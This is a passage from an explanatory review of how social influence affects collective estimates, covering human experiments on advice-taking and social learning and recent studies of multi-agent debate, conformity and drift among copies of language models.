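*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes that organisers take into account how strongly each person resists influence when they combine answers. The proposal is meant for crowds whose members mostly err in the same direction. Social influence there pulls the estimates towards the wrong value, and the apparent agreement makes that value look more reliable.

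### Reconciling the two experiments

The results of the two experiments are compatible, although they seem to conflict on whether influence harms a crowd. Lorenz and colleagues' groups were also decentralised, because everyone in a group saw the same information. Under Becker and colleagues' theory, the groups' combined estimates should therefore have improved, and they did, slightly. Each condition had only 24 group estimates, from 12 groups answering two questions each, so a modest improvement would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

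The studies also emphasised different outcomes. Lorenz and colleagues worried that estimates became less diverse and that people became more confident without good reason, both of which can happen while the average estimate improves. Becker and colleagues asked mainly whether the average improved.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with a total of 2,885 people. They found that the effect of influence depends on the combination of how centralised the network is and how the initial estimates are distributed. By contrast, Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, names centralisation as the key network property for the wisdom of crowds.

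A simple example shows how the two can interact. Suppose the truth is 100, nine people estimate 100 and a tenth estimates 1,100. If all ten have equal influence, they settle on 200. If one person, chosen at random, has half the influence, the group settles on about 156 nine times out of ten, and on 600 otherwise. The centralised group is usually closer to the truth, but its rare mistakes are so large that its expected squared error is almost three times that of the equal group. If the estimates were spread evenly around 100, a dominant member would only add error.

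*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reached a similar conclusion using a mathematical model that reproduces earlier experimental results. In the model, influence can help or harm a crowd, depending on the group's initial diversity and accuracy.

### Confident people who are wrong

Discussion makes groups more accurate when the people who hold on to their estimates are better informed. It can make groups less accurate when a question misleads people into being confident. For example, many people are wrongly sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Most people also don't know which element has the atomic number 40, but they usually realize that they don't know.

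*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* separates these two kinds of difficulty. It reports laboratory experiments based on the Delphi method, in which people revise their anonymous answers after seeing other people's. The groups' final accuracy depended strongly on whether a question was tricky, meaning that people were likely to answer it confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning came from people who had said they were undecided. Differences between questions mattered more than differences between participants, so a group that does well on one question may do badly on the next.

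When people learn from one another, most of the improvement may come from the first exchange. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* describes groups of six who estimated proportions over three rounds. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange, but only to 9.8 after the second. Averaging rules predict this pattern, because later reports mostly contain information that people have already used.

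### How much people listen to advice

While people in these experiments saw several estimates at once, the psychologist Ilan Yaniv studied the simpler case of one person with one adviser. Participants estimated a quantity, such as the year of a historical event, then saw another person's estimate and gave a final answer. They typically gave their own estimate about 70% of the weight and the advice 30%. Better-informed participants discounted the advice more, and everyone gave less weight to advice that was further from their own estimate. Taking advice still made people more accurate.

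People who discount a peer's advice in this way still get most of the benefit of combining estimates. If two independent estimates are equally good, averaging them reduces the error variance by 50%, while weights of 70% and 30% reduce it by 42%, which is more than four-fifths as much. People lose more accuracy when they discount advice from someone who knows much more than they do.

Martins's model, in which distant opinions may be guesses, also predicts that people will give less weight to more distant advice. But people might discount distant advice just because they dislike large revisions, so Yaniv's finding doesn't confirm the model's explanation. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to vary how likely the adviser was to be guessing.

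*Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* describes an experiment in which 59 people saw a peer's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own answer. A model based on their responses suggests that groups can converge on the opinion of a very confident person or on a large cluster of similar opinions. The initial estimates were heavily skewed, as in Lorenz and colleagues' study, but their logarithms were consistent with a normal distribution for 84% of the 32 questions. Models with normally distributed errors may therefore suit the logarithms of people's guesses better than the guesses themselves.

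### Do people reason like Bayesians?

General-knowledge questions can't show whether a group has reached the pooled estimate, because nobody knows exactly what evidence each person has. Economists solve this by supplying each participant's evidence.

In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (2020), Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri placed Indian villagers and Mexican university students in networks of seven. Each person received a private clue about which of two answers was right. In every round they guessed the answer and then saw their neighbours' guesses. The researchers estimated that about a tenth of the villagers and half of the students reasoned like Bayesians. The rest were better described by a version of DeGroot's rule in which people adopt the majority view among the guesses they see.

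Participants could report only which answer they favoured, so the experiment doesn't test Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's result about agents who exchange exact probabilities. But it suggests that a model of a real group should include both kinds of reasoner, in proportions that depend on its members.

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested whether people notice that several reports share a source. Participants saw one signal directly, along with reports that each averaged this signal with a new, independent one. Suppose the direct signal is 20 and three reports each give 15. Each new signal must then be 10, so the average of all four signals is 12.5. Someone who averages the 20 and the three reports as if they were independent gets 16.25, because the first signal is counted several times.

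Many participants made this mistake, while others corrected for the shared signal. Most had the mathematical skill to get the right answer, and drawing their attention to the underlying signals greatly improved their estimates. These results support the assumption that people double count evidence. But participants didn't report back to the sources, so the experiment didn't test whether repeated exchange would make them as falsely certain as agents who keep adding precisions.

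None of these experiments varied how accurately people heard one another, so they don't test Banerjee and Compte's proposal that people hold on to their first estimates to limit the build-up of errors in what they hear. They also leave Aumann's theorem untested. Testing it would be harder, because researchers would need to establish that participants shared a prior and had common knowledge of one another's estimates.

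### Language models that see one another's answers

Researchers can run similar exchanges between copies of a language model. In "multi-agent debate", each copy answers a question, reads the other copies' answers and reasoning, and then answers again. A majority vote usually determines the group's answer.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared this procedure with a vote taken before any exchange. They used groups of five and seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The average accuracies were:

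| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote before any exchange | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of exchange | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of exchange | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds through a central copy | 65.5% | 60.9% |

So most of the benefit of using several copies came from the vote. For Qwen, however, the initial vote beat two rounds of exchange only because of arithmetic, where it was right 99% of the time, compared with 76% for the vote after two rounds. On the other six sets, the initial vote averaged 73.2% and the vote after two rounds 73.4%. For Llama, the initial vote was still about 2.5 percentage points better when arithmetic was excluded.

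Exchange and voting gave almost the same accuracy when Choi and colleagues tried a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, on two sets of questions. When the copies had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, exchange did slightly better than voting on medical questions but much worse on school mathematics.

### Why exchange may not help

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which each agent's belief works like a tally of votes. Suppose an agent's tally has six votes for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The agent answers at random in proportion to the tally, so it is right 60% of the time. It then sees five answers, including its own, and adds a vote for each. If the agents giving those answers are right 60% of the time on average, the expected number of right answers is three. The expected tally is then nine to six, so the right answer still has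 60% of the votes.

The agent's belief in the right answer is therefore a martingale: it may rise or fall in any one discussion, but its expected value stays constant. This result requires the agent's own belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it sees. If those agents were right 80% of the time, the expected tally would be ten to five, and the agent's expected belief would rise to 67%. Choi and colleagues also extend the model to agents with different beliefs and define a measure of the group's overall belief that stays constant on average.

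A vote selects the most common answer, which can be right more often than a single agent's. If five agents independently choose between two answers and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. Exchange makes their answers more alike, so fewer independent errors cancel out in a later vote. If exchange always led all five to agree but favoured neither answer, the vote would be right only 60% of the time.

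The result depends on how the agents use the answers they see. A Bayesian who knew that the five answers were independent and each had a 60% chance of being right would adopt the majority answer and be right 68% of the time. The agents in Choi and colleagues' model instead add the answers to their tallies and continue to choose at random. They also count later answers as new evidence, like the agents who mistake one another's opinions for coin flips.

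Choi and colleagues report that the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly constant across rounds, as the model predicts. But on arithmetic, a group of Qwen copies was 67% accurate after five rounds, compared with 81% for a single copy. If exchanging answers favoured neither right nor wrong ones, the group should not have become less accurate than a single copy, so the model doesn't fully explain this result.

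Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that Hu and colleagues (2025) showed discussion can beat a vote under a different model, if at least one agent starts with an answer that clearly fits the truth better than the alternatives. The other agents can then recognise that answer as stronger evidence instead of counting it as one more vote. Yoa and colleagues therefore have a single model answer first and consult others only when it seems unsure.

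To test how much protecting right answers could help, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop any copy of Qwen from abandoning a right answer. Accuracy after five rounds rose to 82.9%. Without the key, they had copies favour the previous round's majority answer. This made the exchange more accurate, but its best average, 76.3%, was still slightly below the initial vote's.

### From a split to a consensus

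In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) studied how groups of three copies of a language model reach agreement. They tested three models on 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered their answers the same number of times without seeing one another's. This separates the effect of exchanging answers from the benefit of more time to think.

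When groups that started with a 2–1 split became unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer 76% of the time with Qwen, 73% with Llama and 83% with Gemma. For Qwen and Gemma, this rate was almost the same whether the group ended up right or wrong. If each answer's chance of winning matched its initial share of the group, the majority would win 67% of the time. The models seem to follow the majority somewhat more often than this, though for Llama the difference could be due to chance.

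With Qwen and Gemma, the groups were about one percentage point more accurate after three rounds than in their initial vote. The gain with Llama was too small to be conclusive. These results favour exchange slightly more than Choi and colleagues' averages do. One possible reason is that Batra and colleagues allowed longer answers and compared only questions on which every answer was readable. They found that the earlier study's shorter limit would have cut off 28% to 50% of their Qwen model's responses.

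The groups also agreed on wrong answers more often than in the control condition, by between 3.1 and 7.4 percentage points. Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as an effective number of voters. If r is the correlation between the copies' chances of being right, three copies are worth

3 ÷ (1 + 2r)

independent voters. On questions where the copies initially disagreed, this number fell to between 1.02 and 1.07 after twelve rounds, compared with between 1.70 and 2.10 for copies that had only reconsidered alone. The three copies had practically become one voter, as theories of double counting would lead one to expect.

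The models did respond to information about reliability. A peer's described track record (strong or poor) affected their answers more than its described status (professor or ordinary member of the public). A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. This resembles precision weighting, although Batra and colleagues didn't test whether the weights were correct.

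Exchanging answers can also magnify a bias that is barely visible when agents answer alone. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had ten copies of a model choose stocks and found that a modest initial preference for American companies could become shared within a round or two. This happened when the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was low.

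Okawa explains this with a model from physics. In a large group choosing between two options, let m be the share choosing the first minus the share choosing the second. In each round it becomes

new m = tanh(c × m + h)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps m between −1 and 1. The number c measures conformity relative to randomness, and h is the agents' initial bias. If h is 0.01 and c is 0.5, a group that starts evenly split ends with only 51% choosing the favoured option. If c is 1.5, the figure is 93%. The change happens around c = 1, though it is more gradual in small groups.

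Conformity seems to be much weaker on questions of opinion. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions. The models' final choices matched their initial ones in 92% to 97% of cases. Instructions to be friendly or hostile greatly changed how often the models said they agreed with one another, but rarely changed their answers. Frequent statements of agreement may therefore be weak evidence that anyone has changed their mind.

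### Estimates that leave the starting range

Under any averaging rule, every estimate must stay between the lowest and highest starting estimates, even if agents keep some weight on their first estimates. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) tested this prediction by asking groups of three copies of a language model to diagnose diseases from symptoms. Each copy stated its probabilities, saw one other copy's answer, and revised its own over five rounds.

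In 77% of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, at least one copy's probability for the right diagnosis rose more than 10 percentage points above the highest starting value. In one run, it rose from 60% to 93%. Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b passed the same 10-point threshold in about a quarter of runs. The difference between models depends on the threshold, since all three exceeded the starting range by at least 2 points in about 75% of runs.

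Pokharel and Dantu suggest that each copy also moves towards a hidden "anchor", an opinion of its own that may differ from its first answer:

change = a × (neighbour's estimate − own estimate) + b × (anchor − own estimate)

For Llama, this rule explained 44% of the variation in the changes during new runs, compared with about 5% for averaging rules. It was no better than averaging for Qwen and much worse for gpt-oss. The evidence for hidden anchors therefore comes mainly from one model, and Pokharel and Dantu inferred the anchors from that model's answers without finding them inside it.

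Leaving the starting range can be right, as it was when the two coin observers moved from 2/3 to 3/4. But copies of one model that read the same symptoms have little separate evidence to combine. Llama left the range most often, and its groups favoured the right diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for the other two models.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured individual revisions more directly, using 73,080 trials with eight small language models. In each trial, the model had apparently already stated a probability for a claim, and in most trials it then saw a peer's estimate. Dhayalkar calculated the model's new probability from the chances it gave to each possible answer. Between 22% and 68% of the new probabilities fell outside the range between the model's earlier estimate and the peer's.

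The peer didn't cause all of this movement. Dhayalkar had written the model's earlier estimate into the chat, so the model might have been returning to the view it would otherwise have held. He measured this drift in trials without a peer. Counting only revisions that left the range in the direction opposite to the drift reduces the figure to 38% for the smallest model and to between 4% and 13% for the others. When the two estimates were at least 30 percentage points apart, the models also moved away from the peer's estimate in 5% to 24% of trials, which averaging rules with positive weights can't produce.

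Small drifts can build up when many agents talk to one another. Dhayalkar connected 12 copies of a model in various networks for eight rounds. By the end, groups of Gemma-3-4B gave false claims an average probability of 79%, while groups of Llama-3.1-8B gave them 14%. The choice of model changed the result by up to 82 percentage points, and the choice of network by at most 11. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on the measured revisions, the agents ended up believing false claims for four of the eight models.

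Dhayalkar concludes that the network hardly matters, partly because its connectivity didn't predict the final average in the simulations. But under averaging rules, too, connectivity mainly affects how quickly agents agree. If starting opinions are unrelated to agents' positions in a large network, averaging will usually leave the group near its starting average, however well connected the network is. The drift is much better evidence against averaging than the fact that connectivity didn't predict the outcome. The way agents communicate can still affect accuracy. Choi and colleagues found that groups did worse than a single copy when all answers went through a central copy.
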